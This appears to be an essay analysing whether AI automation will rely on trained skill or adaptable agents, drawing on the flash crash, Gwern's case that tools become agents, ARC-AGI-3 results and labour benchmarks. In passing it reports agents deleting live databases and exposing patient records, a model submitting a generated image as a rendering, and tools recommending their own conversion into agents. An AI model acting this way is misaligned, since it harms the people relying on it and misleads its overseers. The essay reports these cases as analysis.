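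At 2:32 p.m., when investors were already nervous, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. The company had once needed more than five hours to sell that many contracts, using a mixture of manual trading and more careful programs. This time the sale took 20 minutes.

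The program's own sales increased the trading volume, which made the program sell faster. Suppose each contract it sold led to m contracts of trading in the next minute. The program would respond by selling 0.09m more, so its sales would keep growing if m were above about 11. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that high-frequency traders, who hold positions only briefly, were rapidly passing the same contracts back and forth. There weren't plenty of buyers that afternoon, even though high volume often means that there are.

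Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. The main indices, already down more than 4 percent on the day, fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly.

Researchers disagree about how much automated trading was to blame. The slides for *The Flash Crash*, a study of the trading records, conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded as they had on the previous three days, though behavior that is harmless on an ordinary day can still make an unusual day worse. According to an SEC speech about the investigation, the mutual fund's program sold half of its contracts after 2:45, when the price was already recovering, so its selling can't be the whole explanation.

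### Would people notice in time?

Defenders of trained skill can reply that brittle systems fail visibly and can't carry out a takeover. They are right about takeovers. Knight's router didn't resist its engineers or look for another way into the market, as a scheming general agent might have done. A fault doesn't adapt when people try to repair it, so the worst outcomes are much less likely.

Visibility is less reassuring, because people can see that something is wrong well before they stop it. From about 8 a.m. on the day of Knight's loss, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned Power Peg, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Senior staff then saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit, which wasn't connected to anything that could stop the trading. Robodebt's errors were public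 for almost three years before the government gave up the method. A bad loan is harder to detect, because it looks like a good one until the borrower stops paying, and an AI checker with the same blind spot would approve it too.

Visible accidents could at least teach people to prevent larger ones. Knight had such an accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used test data by mistake and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm corrected that system but didn't ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders, and within a year it had lost about 60 times as much.

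### Which failures would be permanent

Society as a whole can recover from most of these harms. In the comparison of the whole transition, p includes only lasting catastrophes during the period of trained skill, so even a very expensive market crash adds little to it, though a failure in military warning systems could add much more.

A false warning of a missile attack causes irreversible harm if leaders retaliate before anyone discovers the mistake. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were approaching, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Suppose that satellites and radar each produce a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the alarms are independent, both occur on the same day about once in 2,700 years. If one model interprets both sets of signals, and a tenth of the false alarms have a shared cause,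 both occur on the same day about once in 27 years, and leaders would mistake one error for two independent confirmations.

The warning systems of two hostile countries could also react to each other. If each treats the other's higher alert as a sign of attack, both may escalate even though neither has malfunctioned. In the 2010 crash, the exchange could pause trading for everyone, and did so for five seconds. DWW's *SEC issues flash crash report* discusses extending that pause to five minutes. Nobody has the authority to pause two opposing armies. Governments can reduce the danger by keeping people in charge of any launch and giving them more time to decide, but an enemy with automated systems may leave them less time.

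The harm from a failure in electricity, water or food supply depends mostly on how long it lasts. A city with three days' supply of food and medicine can survive a two-day breakdown without much harm, but a ten-day breakdown could kill a great many people. Automation may lengthen repairs, because the services that find faults and order parts could depend on the systems that have failed, and few people may still know how to run them by hand.

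Reverting to an earlier version is the obvious remedy for a bad update, although at Knight it made matters worse. If the world has changed rather than the software, no earlier version will work and someone has to find a new solution. Machines that are poor at unfamiliar problems would help least in that case.

Even a deadly regional breakdown would leave other regions able to send food and engineers. A permanent catastrophe would require automated systems across most of the world to fail at about the same time and stay broken until supplies ran out. Differences in equipment, weather and local rules make this unlikely, but they would protect people less if every region came to rely on the same few models.

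## The objection that competition favors adaptable agents

A company that loses money because its automated systems can't cope with change has a reason to replace them. If most companies are in this position, the period in which automation relies on trained skill could be short. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will favor agents over tools that leave every action to people, because agents don't have to wait for slower humans and because the freedom to act makes a system more intelligent.

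### The slow human step

Gwern relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up one part of a process. If f is the share of the original time that this part takes, and s is how many times faster it becomes, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

The term 1 − f is the part that stays as slow as before. In Gwern's example, a person and the software each account for half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, so f is 0.5. Software ten times as fast makes the decisions only 1.8 times as fast, and even infinitely fast software would just double their speed. A rival with no person in the process doesn't have this limit. Gwern therefore finds Knight Capital's losses unsurprising, since no firm of that kind could stay profitable with many people in its trading process.

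The case for removing the person gets stronger as the software gets faster. If the person and the original software each take half the decision time, removing the person makes decisions twice as fast. Once the software is ten times as fast, the person takes up 91 percent of the remaining time, and removing them makes decisions 11 times as fast. In general, when the software is s times as fast as the original, removing the person makes decisions s + 1 times as fast. A firm that sensibly employs someone to approve decisions one year may find the delay unacceptable a few years later, even though the person is no slower than before.

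People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", human players consult chess programs during the game. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to check for blunders. Later, players mostly chose among moves the programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, players were increasingly losing through their own mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click. But the rules of chess never change, so this history shows only that people can become a handicap on familiar problems.

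Customers often want a result more than they want advice. Someone who asks Google Maps for a route would usually rather get there without driving. Gwern doubts that Google Maps is even the pure tool Karnofsky took it for. Google presumably tests different versions on its users and keeps those that increase use. Drivers who follow the directions also change the traffic that the software then measures. Gwern calls such software a "secret agent", though it may be more accurate to call the company the agent and the software its tool.

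In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues think the pressure for speed could spread well beyond finance. If most people had AI assistants to bargain for them over things like holiday bookings, the assistants might exchange offers faster and faster in search of better deals. A customer who insisted on approving every offer would be at a disadvantage.

### Decisions that can wait

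Drexler agrees that AI will take over decisions where speed is critical, such as guiding missiles or trading shares. He doesn't expect it to take over strategic decisions, which have higher stakes and less clear criteria and are usually less urgent. An AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options and let people choose. Slow decisions can also prepare fast responses. The United States, for example, has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, and that strategy includes a swift counterstrike. Drexler therefore expects senior decision makers to keep their authority unless someone forces them out.

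Amdahl's law supports him here. If a company spends two weeks choosing a plan and five years building the factories, removing people from the choice speeds up the project by less than 1 percent.

Most paid work consists of small decisions, which can add up to a strategy. If two retailers use pricing agents that respond to each other's price cuts within seconds, they could be in a price war before either board has met. Drexler suggests that a leader short of time could scan a menu of good options and choose quickly by instinct. The leader would keep the authority, but the system that drew up the menu would have made most of the decision.

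War is the hardest case for Drexler. *Drexler on AI Risk*, a review of his report, describes a strong incentive to get ahead of the competition in military AI. An army could give its machines slightly more control than its enemy does in order to react sooner, and the enemy could then do the same, though each change might look tactical. Drexler could fairly reply that neither side needs to automate the decision to go to war, but this helps only if a war begins with such a decision rather than with an exchange of automatic responses.

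### Acting in order to learn

Gwern's argument about intelligence is that a system gets better results if it can choose what to compute, read and try. Attention, now common in neural networks, lets them give more weight to the most relevant parts of their input, such as particular words in a sentence being translated. Other methods let a network spend longer on harder questions. During training, an algorithm can pick the examples it will learn most from or search for a better network design. An algorithm with access to the outside world can also run experiments.

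Choosing examples well can greatly reduce the amount of data a system needs. Suppose a system has to find a material's melting point within a range of 1,000 degrees, using tests that show only whether a sample melted. If it tests random temperatures, it needs on the order of 1,000 tests to find the answer to within a degree or so. It needs only about ten if it can choose each temperature to halve the remaining range. As the permitted error ε shrinks, the number of tests grows roughly as 1/ε with random testing, but only as log(1/ε) when the system chooses. Gwern takes this comparison from a survey by the computer scientist Burr Settles. It is a toy problem, and real problems are rarely so simple.

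Some skills are very hard to learn without acting. A record of random movements by a robot arm would probably contain no successful grips, so a system trained only on that record would have no successes to learn from. An agent can try a movement, see how close it came and try again. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, but it became better than any human by playing against itself.

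Human examples also omit some situations that a program may face. Go programs that have learned only from human games, for instance, can respond badly to strategies so poor that no person would use them. Gwern points out that a tool might be safe in that it isn't an agent, yet very unsafe because it performs badly outside routine use. Such brittleness causes accidents, and Gwern expects agents to be less brittle because they have explored more situations.

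More exploration gives a system broader trained skill, but not necessarily fluid intelligence. AlphaGo's games against itself led to positions that no human had reached, but only in Go. A company could also keep the exploration inside its laboratory, where an algorithm would choose the training examples and run experiments, and then sell a translator that only translates. Gwern's argument therefore shows more about the value of agency in building AI than about what customers will buy. Some of his examples hardly involve agency, since a translation network that uses attention still returns one text and stops.

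### Can an agent always match a tool?

Gwern also gives a "trivial proof" that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can choose to do nothing except give advice, and it is then behaving as a tool. If T is the set of ways in which a tool can behave, A is the larger set available to an agent, and V is the value of the results, then

(highest V in A) ≥ (highest V in T).

When actions don't help, the best agent does as well as the best tool. When they do help, it can do better.

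The inequality is correct, but it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and a company has to use whatever its training produces. Gwern mentions two relevant assumptions, that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and that it has enough time ahead of it for exploration to be worthwhile.

These assumptions can fail in ordinary businesses. An agent that runs a chemical plant might waste $20,000 of materials while learning when to intervene, then save $100 a day compared with a tool that only gives advice. The agent would take 200 days to break even, so a plant that changed its process every six months would do better with the tool. An agent that learned from a tenth of the experience could break even in 20 days. Fluid intelligence would therefore make agents worth buying where conditions change too quickly for slower learners.

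V also has to include everything the buyer cares about. An agent with access to a firm's bank account can do more good than a tool, but also more harm. If V omits rare disasters, training could produce an agent that scores better than the tool but is worse for the buyer. Gwern also acknowledges that systems that learn to act can be harder to build and need much more computation, and calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch".

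The computer scientist Boaz Barak has replied to Gwern that agents will get most of their intelligence from training that involves no agency. He thinks it is hard to find a better way to turn computation into intelligence than training a large model to predict existing data. He says that 99.9 percent of the computation for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, went into training it to predict text, and that a light addition then made it a useful chatbot. Barak accepts that agents will be built and will be useful, and he doesn't claim that people must always approve their actions. He regards agents as a specialization rather than a superior competitor to tools.

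Barak's reply is a good answer to the claim that a highly intelligent system must be an agent. But if prediction takes 99.9 percent of the computation, agents may be more likely, because a company that already has a good predictor might turn it into an agent at little extra cost, and so might its competitors. The share of computation also doesn't show how much the last stage adds, just as a steering wheel's share of the cost of a car doesn't show how much the wheel matters. Developers have since relied much more on training by reward, so the proportions for GPT-3.5 are probably out of date.

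### Plans that turn tools into agents

A tool might also recommend its own conversion into an agent. In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, imagines someone asking a tool how best to achieve a goal with the resources they have. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be the most capable thing they own. For almost any goal, the best plan may then be to turn the tool into an agent that pursues it. The plan might not make this explicit. It could involve copying the tool's software into another system, or lead people to consult the tool constantly and do whatever it advises.

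One reader objected that a tool told to do a limited task and stop would be disobeying its instructions if it created an agent that kept working. Google Maps, for example, doesn't direct someone to Timbuktu when they ask for the way to Tunbridge Wells. The reply, much like Dai's point about a plan for curing cancer, was that the tool can stop as instructed but leave behind a plan that may still create an agent. The discussion did not settle how far the argument applies beyond toy examples.

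Armstrong had in mind a tool intelligent enough to recognize its own potential. Today a language model could give the same advice with much less insight. If a shop owner asks for the cheapest way to answer customers' letters, the model may suggest an AI agent simply because many people have written that agents save money. The owner would still have to accept the suggestion, and might do so mainly because other shops already had.

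### From agency to fluid intelligence

The owners of an automated trading program want it to have agency but may be satisfied with trained skill, so demand for agency does not by itself imply demand for fluid intelligence.

Gwern quotes Nick Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* that a modern economy contains far too many different tasks for anyone to write special software for each. Even if someone could, some of the tasks would change before the work was finished. Software that could learn new tasks by itself would therefore have great advantages.

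Adaptable agents also cause fewer delays because they need a person's help less often. Suppose an agent takes six seconds over each step, but one step in 100 is unfamiliar and requires a half-hour wait for help. On average, 100 steps then take 40 minutes, of which 30 are waiting. Making the agent ten times faster reduces the total only to 31 minutes. If the agent keeps its original speed but can handle nine out of ten unfamiliar steps by itself, the total falls to 13 minutes. Once people no longer approve routine steps, much of the remaining delay may come from exceptions, and the firm will pay to have fewer of them.

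The firm may not need fluid intelligence for this. If the same surprises keep occurring, the supplier can collect examples and retrain the agent every month. Fluid intelligence is more useful when surprises rarely repeat, or when the firm can't wait for a person or the next round of training. Drexler thinks events will rarely be surprising and urgent enough to require a large change of strategy at superhuman speed. He may well be right about strategy, but smaller surprises that need a quick response are common. For example, a delivery robot may find a flooded street, or a computer network may face a new form of attack.

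Rivals are especially likely to create problems that don't repeat. Tomašev and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that more capable AI assistants negotiate better deals for their users. If an assistant always gave in after three refusals, the other side could learn to refuse three times, and the assistant would keep losing until someone retrained it. Competition should therefore favor fluid intelligence more strongly in bargaining, computer security and war than in payroll or translation.

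Strong demand for adaptable agents doesn't ensure that anyone can supply them. Firms would have paid well for adaptable machines decades ago, but nobody could build them. The prospect of profit attracts money and researchers, but the research may take a long time to succeed.

### What developers provide for agents

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) offers some evidence about demand. It examines 177,436 "tools", which are functions that an agent can call to do something such as read a file or send an email. (A tool in this sense is not a tool AI.) The tools come from public servers, small programs that each offer one or more tools through the Model Context Protocol, the leading open standard for connecting agents to other software.

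Stein began with 73,338 possible servers, found mainly on the code-sharing site GitHub, and used a language model to help narrow them down to 19,388. The model also classified each tool by whether it gathers information, analyzes it or changes something, and by whether it works in a narrow setting, such as one company's ticket database, or an open one, such as the web. Human experts who checked samples agreed with the model's labels 81 percent of the time on what a tool does, but only 72 percent of the time on how general it is.

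The number of public tools rose from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026. Server downloads rose from 80,000 to 14 million over the same period, although Stein had download records for only 3,854 servers. Tools that change something made up 27 percent of downloads in November 2024 and 65 percent in February 2026. For servers from registered companies, the share rose from 21 to 71 percent. This strongly supports Gwern's claim that users want systems that act.

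The shift towards general-purpose tools was smaller. Their share of downloads rose from 41 to 50 percent, largely because of tools that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer. Among published servers, the general-purpose share stayed at about 21 percent. Developers still produced mostly narrow tools, but users downloaded the relatively few general ones very often.

AI may also be making narrow tools cheaper to produce. The share of new servers with detectable AI assistance rose from 6 percent in January 2025 to 62 percent in February 2026. If this continues, specialized software for a huge range of tasks may become more practical than Bostrom expected. Drexler's model depends on something similar, since it treats developing new services as a service.

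A general-purpose tool doesn't make an agent adaptable. A browser gives an agent access to almost any website, but the agent may still fail on one that works in an unfamiliar way. An agent that uses a browser to fill in the same form every morning would count towards the general-purpose total. The study therefore provides good evidence of growing interest in agency but little evidence about fluid intelligence.

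Even the evidence about agency comes mostly from one kind of work. Tools for software development and other computing tasks made up 67 percent of the total, and servers mainly for such work received 90 percent of downloads. Stein cannot count private software and counts installations rather than use, so the figures may mostly show what developers are trying out. Some of the growth must come from the spread of the standard, which appeared only in November 2024.

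Agents are gaining access to some riskier work. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. In other high-stakes occupations, agents' tools usually handle less critical tasks. Medical tools, for example, can process images but not authorize prescriptions.

### What could hold buyers back

Many firms still keep the human step that Gwern expects competition to remove. Stein cites a survey in which 68 percent of those using agents restricted them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervened. The firms may have been cautious, or the agents may not have been reliable enough to finish long jobs alone. If poor reliability is the reason, firms will probably loosen the limits as agents improve.

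Gwern accepts that regulation, the fear of rare disasters and the risk of many systems failing together could slow or even stop the adoption of agents in some places, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue. How much a firm worries about a disaster depends partly on how much of the damage it would have to pay for. For example, an agent might save $100,000 a year but have a 1 percent annual chance of causing $50 million of damage. The expected damage is $500,000 a year, so a firm that had to pay all of it would do better without the agent. If the firm had to pay only a tenth, the agent would look profitable.

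Even a firm that had never had an accident could notice this risk if its insurer charged a high premium or required a person to approve large payments. Insurers might also refuse to cover the worst losses, because they depend on their customers having accidents at different times, and firms that use copies of the same model may have accidents at the same time. A refusal would give firms a reason to supervise their agents more closely.

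According to Stein, agents in commercial use have already deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. The rapid growth in downloads continued despite these accidents, though it might have been faster without them. Stein's figures end five months before the attack on Hugging Face, so they can't show whether an incident on that scale makes buyers more cautious.

Greater caution wouldn't necessarily lead firms to prefer systems without fluid intelligence. A firm that has to pay for accidents will want fewer of them, and an agent that can recognize unfamiliar conditions may cause fewer than one that can't. A hospital, for example, might require a doctor to approve every prescription but still pay more for a system that notices when a patient's symptoms don't fit any familiar disease.

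## Whether adaptability still lags behind trained skill

Whether a hospital can already buy such a system depends on how adaptable machines have become. The scenario requires them to stay poor at unfamiliar problems while they take over many familiar jobs. By late 2026 there was evidence on both, but researchers mostly measure adaptability with puzzles and automation with paid work.

### A game without instructions

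The best-known test of adaptability is ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the abstract puzzles that Chollet introduced in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do, what the rules are or how to win, and has to work these out by exploring and plan a way to reach the goal. Each game has several levels that build on one another. The games contain no words, numbers or conventions such as green for "go", so general knowledge should help little.

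The Foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco, paying them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they solved. Ten people attempted each game, and half of all attempts took less than about seven and a half minutes. The Foundation kept a game only if at least two people finished every level on their first try. Its claim that humans can solve 100 percent of the games is therefore true of people collectively, but a typical person might fail quite a few.

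Scores depend on how many actions the player needs. If h is the human baseline for a level (roughly the median among the people who finished it) and a is the number of actions the AI system takes, the system's score for that level is

(h/a)².

A system that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 1 percent. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus, later levels count for more, and an unfinished level scores zero. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system can think for any length of time between them.

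### From half a percent to 62.7 percent

When the Foundation released the test in March 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50 percent. The Foundation stops a system once it has used five times the baseline number of actions, so any level the system finishes earns at least 4 percent of its possible score. Opus 4.6 therefore finished levels worth at most an eighth of the total.

The record was 30.16 percent by July 24, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). On September 3, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7 percent. Both scores come from ARC Prize's own scaffolding, the software around a model that can give it memory and tools. This "Standard harness" does little more than let a model carry its own notes from one move to the next. Astra scored 99.9 percent with different scaffolding, as Constantin reports in *Astra's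 AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026).

The squared formula makes the rise look more sudden than it was. A system that finished every level would score 25 percent if it took twice as many actions as the baseline, and about 63 percent if it took 26 percent more. But a different formula would not close the gap between Opus 4.6 and Astra, because Opus 4.6 mostly didn't finish the levels.

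The scores aren't perfectly comparable. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the Foundation changed its prompt to invite models more explicitly to keep notes, and didn't retest the six earlier models because of the cost. Opus 4.8 still scored only 1.5 percent, so the new wording probably explains little of the later gains. The Foundation also tested Opus 5 only at its "high" reasoning setting. Astra scored 54.8 percent at its own "high" setting, but the two companies may not mean the same thing by the term.

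The Foundation also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96 percent of levels. This figure probably describes the run with the other scaffolding, or only the levels that Astra finished. If it covered all the levels in the run that scored 62.7 percent, the formula would have given Astra more than 90 percent.

The Foundation doesn't seem to have published a higher Standard-harness score since then, but there is newer evidence from robotics. In November 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which it says has become much better at controlling robots, even on tasks it was never explicitly trained to do. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that it scored 64.9 percent on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 29.8 percent for Astra. This is a developer's claim about its own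 product, and a model "never explicitly trained" on a task may still have had a lot of practice on similar ones.

### Could the models have practised?

There is good reason to suspect that high scores on the older ARC tests partly reflect training on similar puzzles rather than adaptability. A developer can ask a model to invent millions of such puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, which leaves the model much less to work out on the real test. The Foundation believes this happened with the first two versions, whether or not anyone intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model used the correct ARC numbering for colors, which the prompt hadn't mentioned.

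For the third version, the Foundation designed the private games to differ from the public ones. This prevents a model from memorizing answers, but a developer could still train it on exploration games in general. Opus 5 was the first record holder whose developers could have known the format while building the model.

If practice explains the rise, models should improve much less on unfamiliar games of other kinds. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes one such check, a private set of puzzle games called Witness. Opus 5 also beat Opus 4.8 on these games, but by a much smaller margin than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

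Guanghan Ning, who built Witness, thinks this pattern fits training on the genre. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation replied that one bad result could be an isolated lapse, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite being far behind overall. Ning later agreed that the improvement, though small, extended beyond the genre. I think the check shows that some of the jump came from practice, but not how much, and it predates Astra.

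The March scores may also have been too low. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five games that imitate the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games but use short strings of text instead of grids. On these, people no longer needed fewer steps than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40 percent on the official test. The logic couldn't be copied exactly, and five games is a small sample. But if part of the original difficulty was visual, the March scores understated how well models could discover rules, and part of the later rise came from handling grids better. The Foundation doubts that perception was the obstacle, because Opus 4.6 could solve some games once researchers gave it a suitable strategy.

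### Small worlds and large bills

ARC-AGI-3 games are also much simpler than most jobs. Nothing moves until the player does, a failed attempt does no damage, and everything relevant is on the screen. A new employee may have to find out who knows the answer, or notice that two managers want different things. If models succeed because the games are simple, they should do much worse at jobs where they have to gather the relevant facts themselves.

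*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) makes this doubt more specific. The study had people think aloud while playing ARC-AGI-3 and found that they explored without a definite hypothesis more often than AI systems did, although both frequently tested hypotheses. It recommends new tests that challenge familiar assumptions and require players to accumulate evidence and recover from mistakes. A model that relies on forming a good hypothesis early might do well in a small game but badly in a setting where its first ten hypotheses are all wrong.

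Cost is a simpler problem. Astra's run cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 a game. The Foundation's human players played about nine games in a session, so they were paid roughly $20 a game. At these prices, firms would use adaptable AI for a fault that stops a factory and leave smaller unexpected problems to people.

If this doubt is justified, there will be a delay, but it should shrink as prices fall. The test results suggest that more reasoning could lower prices by reducing the number of moves a model needs. Testing Astra at its medium reasoning setting cost $48,090, and it scored 38.6 percent. At its maximum setting it needed fewer moves, so the test cost little more than half as much, and it scored 62.7 percent. On a harder problem, the extra reasoning might cost more than it saves.

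### What Chollet makes of it

When the benchmark came out, Chollet said that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. By that standard, the rise from 0.50 to 62.7 percent in under six months qualifies.

He also cared how the improvement was achieved. In July he ruled out scaffolding built specifically for the benchmark but accepted general-purpose settings available to every customer, as long as the company reports the settings and the cost (the exchange is in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). Both statements predate Astra.

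The Foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A hundred or so games can sample that ability but can't establish that an AI has it. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, reasoning models in the spring of 2026 could automate a field if they had enough knowledge of it and could get exact feedback on whether their answers were correct, but they still depended on human intelligence in other fields.

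This is very close to the scenario of automation by trained skill, in which AI improves rapidly at programming and mathematics, improves more slowly at work that is hard to grade, and has little ability to move from one to the other without new training.

### How much work has AI automated?

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects that clients had paid for, such as architectural drawings, animated advertisements and data analysis. The projects came from 358 freelancers, who took a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9 hours per project. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

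When the index appeared, the best agent automated 2.5 percent of projects. Less than a year later, the best agent, Anthropic's Fable 5, automated 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Opus 4.8 reached 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3 percent. Some of the rise came from better conditions. The newer agents had up to 24 hours for each project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticized their drafts. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, three times the others' budget.

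Projects that took people longer were no harder for the agents. They took minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would have taken a person hours, yet failed at transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly. Uneven training would produce this pattern. Many of the failures seem to come from weak trained skills, particularly in using professional software, rather than from novelty in the projects. In one case, GPT-5.5 built a crude, untextured 3D model of a bathroom and submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a proper rendering.

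The index leaves out physical labor and projects that involve dealing directly with the client. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) adds that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean AI could do a whole job. On the other hand, the published results don't include Astra.

Epoch AI tested Astra and other models on some of its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Astra and Fable 5.1 led with an average of 65 percent of the marks. A manager may need as long to find and repair the faulty third as to do the task again, so the score overstates how useful the work is. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, then tested six models, including the successors to Astra and Fable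 5.1, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Figures for the whole economy are lower still. The Census Bureau put the share of US firms using AI at 22 percent in July 2026, and a firm can use AI without automating much. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) tracks 12 signs of economic transformation and found no evidence of transformation in seven as of May.

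Even in programming, where AI is strongest, it increases activity more than finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. One explanation is that programmers still have to handle everything unusual. Another is that meetings, testing and approvals take as long as before. By Amdahl's law, if writing code took 36 percent of the time needed for a release and became 2.8 times as fast, releases would rise by only 30 percent, even if nothing unusual ever happened.

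### Has the scenario been overtaken?

On one reading, adaptability is arriving before mass automation, because machines have become good at unfamiliar games while AI still does a small part of the world's work. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI goes further and says Astra likely marks the onset of AGI, which the company defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Epoch AI's results are hard to reconcile with that definition.

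On the other reading, adaptability in games doesn't carry over to work, and the scenario remains open. Astra's results offer some support for this, since it did very well on ARC-AGI-3 and still fell short of Epoch's standard. But the evidence is ambiguous. A model may fail at graphic design because it can't handle an unfamiliar brief, which is a lack of fluid intelligence, or because it isn't good enough at graphic design, in which case trained skill isn't ready to automate the work either.

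Low adoption weakens the case that widespread automation will arrive before adaptable AI. People often cite it as evidence that AI is less capable than its test scores suggest, and they may be right. But if firms take ten years to adopt the systems they can already buy, developers have ten years to build adaptable ones. For automation to come first, either it has to speed up a great deal or progress in adaptability has to stall.

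I think the strong form of the scenario, in which machines do most work while being nearly helpless with anything new, is now unlikely. Opus 4.6 nearly fit that description on ARC-AGI-3 in March, but Astra didn't in September, even if practice explains much of the difference. A weaker form is still plausible. Machines might adapt well in small settings where they can experiment freely and see at once whether they succeeded, but much less well in a law office or a hospital, where they can't.

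There is already some sign of adaptability outside games. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes a request to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console, apparently with no public instructions available. Fable 5.2 read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to light the keys and read the knob, and wrote six games that worked on the first try. This is one trial by an enthusiast, in programming, where models have had the most practice and can test their code by running it. The weaker form of the scenario allows for this kind of success. A better test would give the model a few weeks to learn a job as a new employee would, in a trade that developers had neglected and where results could not be checked quickly.

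## Whether search, memory and tools make adaptable systems from trained skills

To learn a job over several weeks, a system must store what it finds out, but a network does not change with use once its training ends. Developers therefore add software that lets the network test ideas, keep notes and run programs. If such software is enough to make a system adaptable, automation could stop relying on trained skill without anyone inventing a new kind of network.

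### How AlphaGo combines skill with search

The parts are easiest to tell apart in AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo. DeepMind (2017) trained it entirely by having it play against itself, starting from random moves instead of human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how it works.

A neural network looks at a position, gives each possible move a probability P, and estimates which player will win. A search then plays out continuations in simulation. At each position it follows the move with the highest value of

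Q + U, where U is proportional to P / (1 + N).

N is the number of times the search has already tried the move, and Q is the network's average estimate for the positions that followed. Suppose for simplicity that U equals P / (1 + N), and that the network gives move A a probability P of 0.6 and move B a probability of 0.1. After five tries of A, its U has fallen to 0.1, the same as that of the untried B, so the search will turn to B if A has led to bad positions. The network's training therefore determines which moves the search tries first, and the search then tests whether those moves are good.

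During training, the program runs 1,600 simulations for each move, which takes about 0.4 seconds, and tends to play the move it tried most often. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. Training then brings the network's probabilities closer to the search's choices, and its estimates closer to the actual results. A move that was first found by search can become the network's first suggestion, and the next search starts from that suggestion.

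Silver and colleagues also let the finished network play without any search, always choosing its most probable move. Its Elo rating was 3,055, compared with 5,185 for the full program. A gap of 200 points gives the stronger player a 75 percent chance of winning, so a gap of 2,130 implies odds of more than 100,000 to one. Even without search, the network was nearly as strong as the complete 2015 version of AlphaGo, which was rated 3,144 and had beaten the European champion.

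AlphaGo Zero has a great deal of fluid intelligence if that means how much a system gains from full thinking time, but little by Chollet's definition, because this version played 29 million practice games and learned only Go. A person playing ten games a day would need about 8,000 years to play that many.

### Why this is harder outside Go

AlphaGo Zero's search can compute exactly which position each move leads to, and the program can play millions of games to the end and record who won. A company considering closing a factory has to guess how workers, customers and rivals will respond. It can't repeat the decision millions of times, and it may need five years to learn whether it chose well.

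Searching through more options can even increase the error in a system's estimate of the one it picks. Suppose a system compares 1,000 equally good plans, and its estimates of their profits are typically off by $1 million. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the plan that looks best will look about $3.2 million better than it is. AlphaGo Zero's network also makes estimation errors, but the results of finished games correct them.

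Programming and some mathematics are closer to Go, because a computer can check the results. Most other work needs a substitute for Go's rules, and developers have tried using other AI models for this.

### Search without a referee

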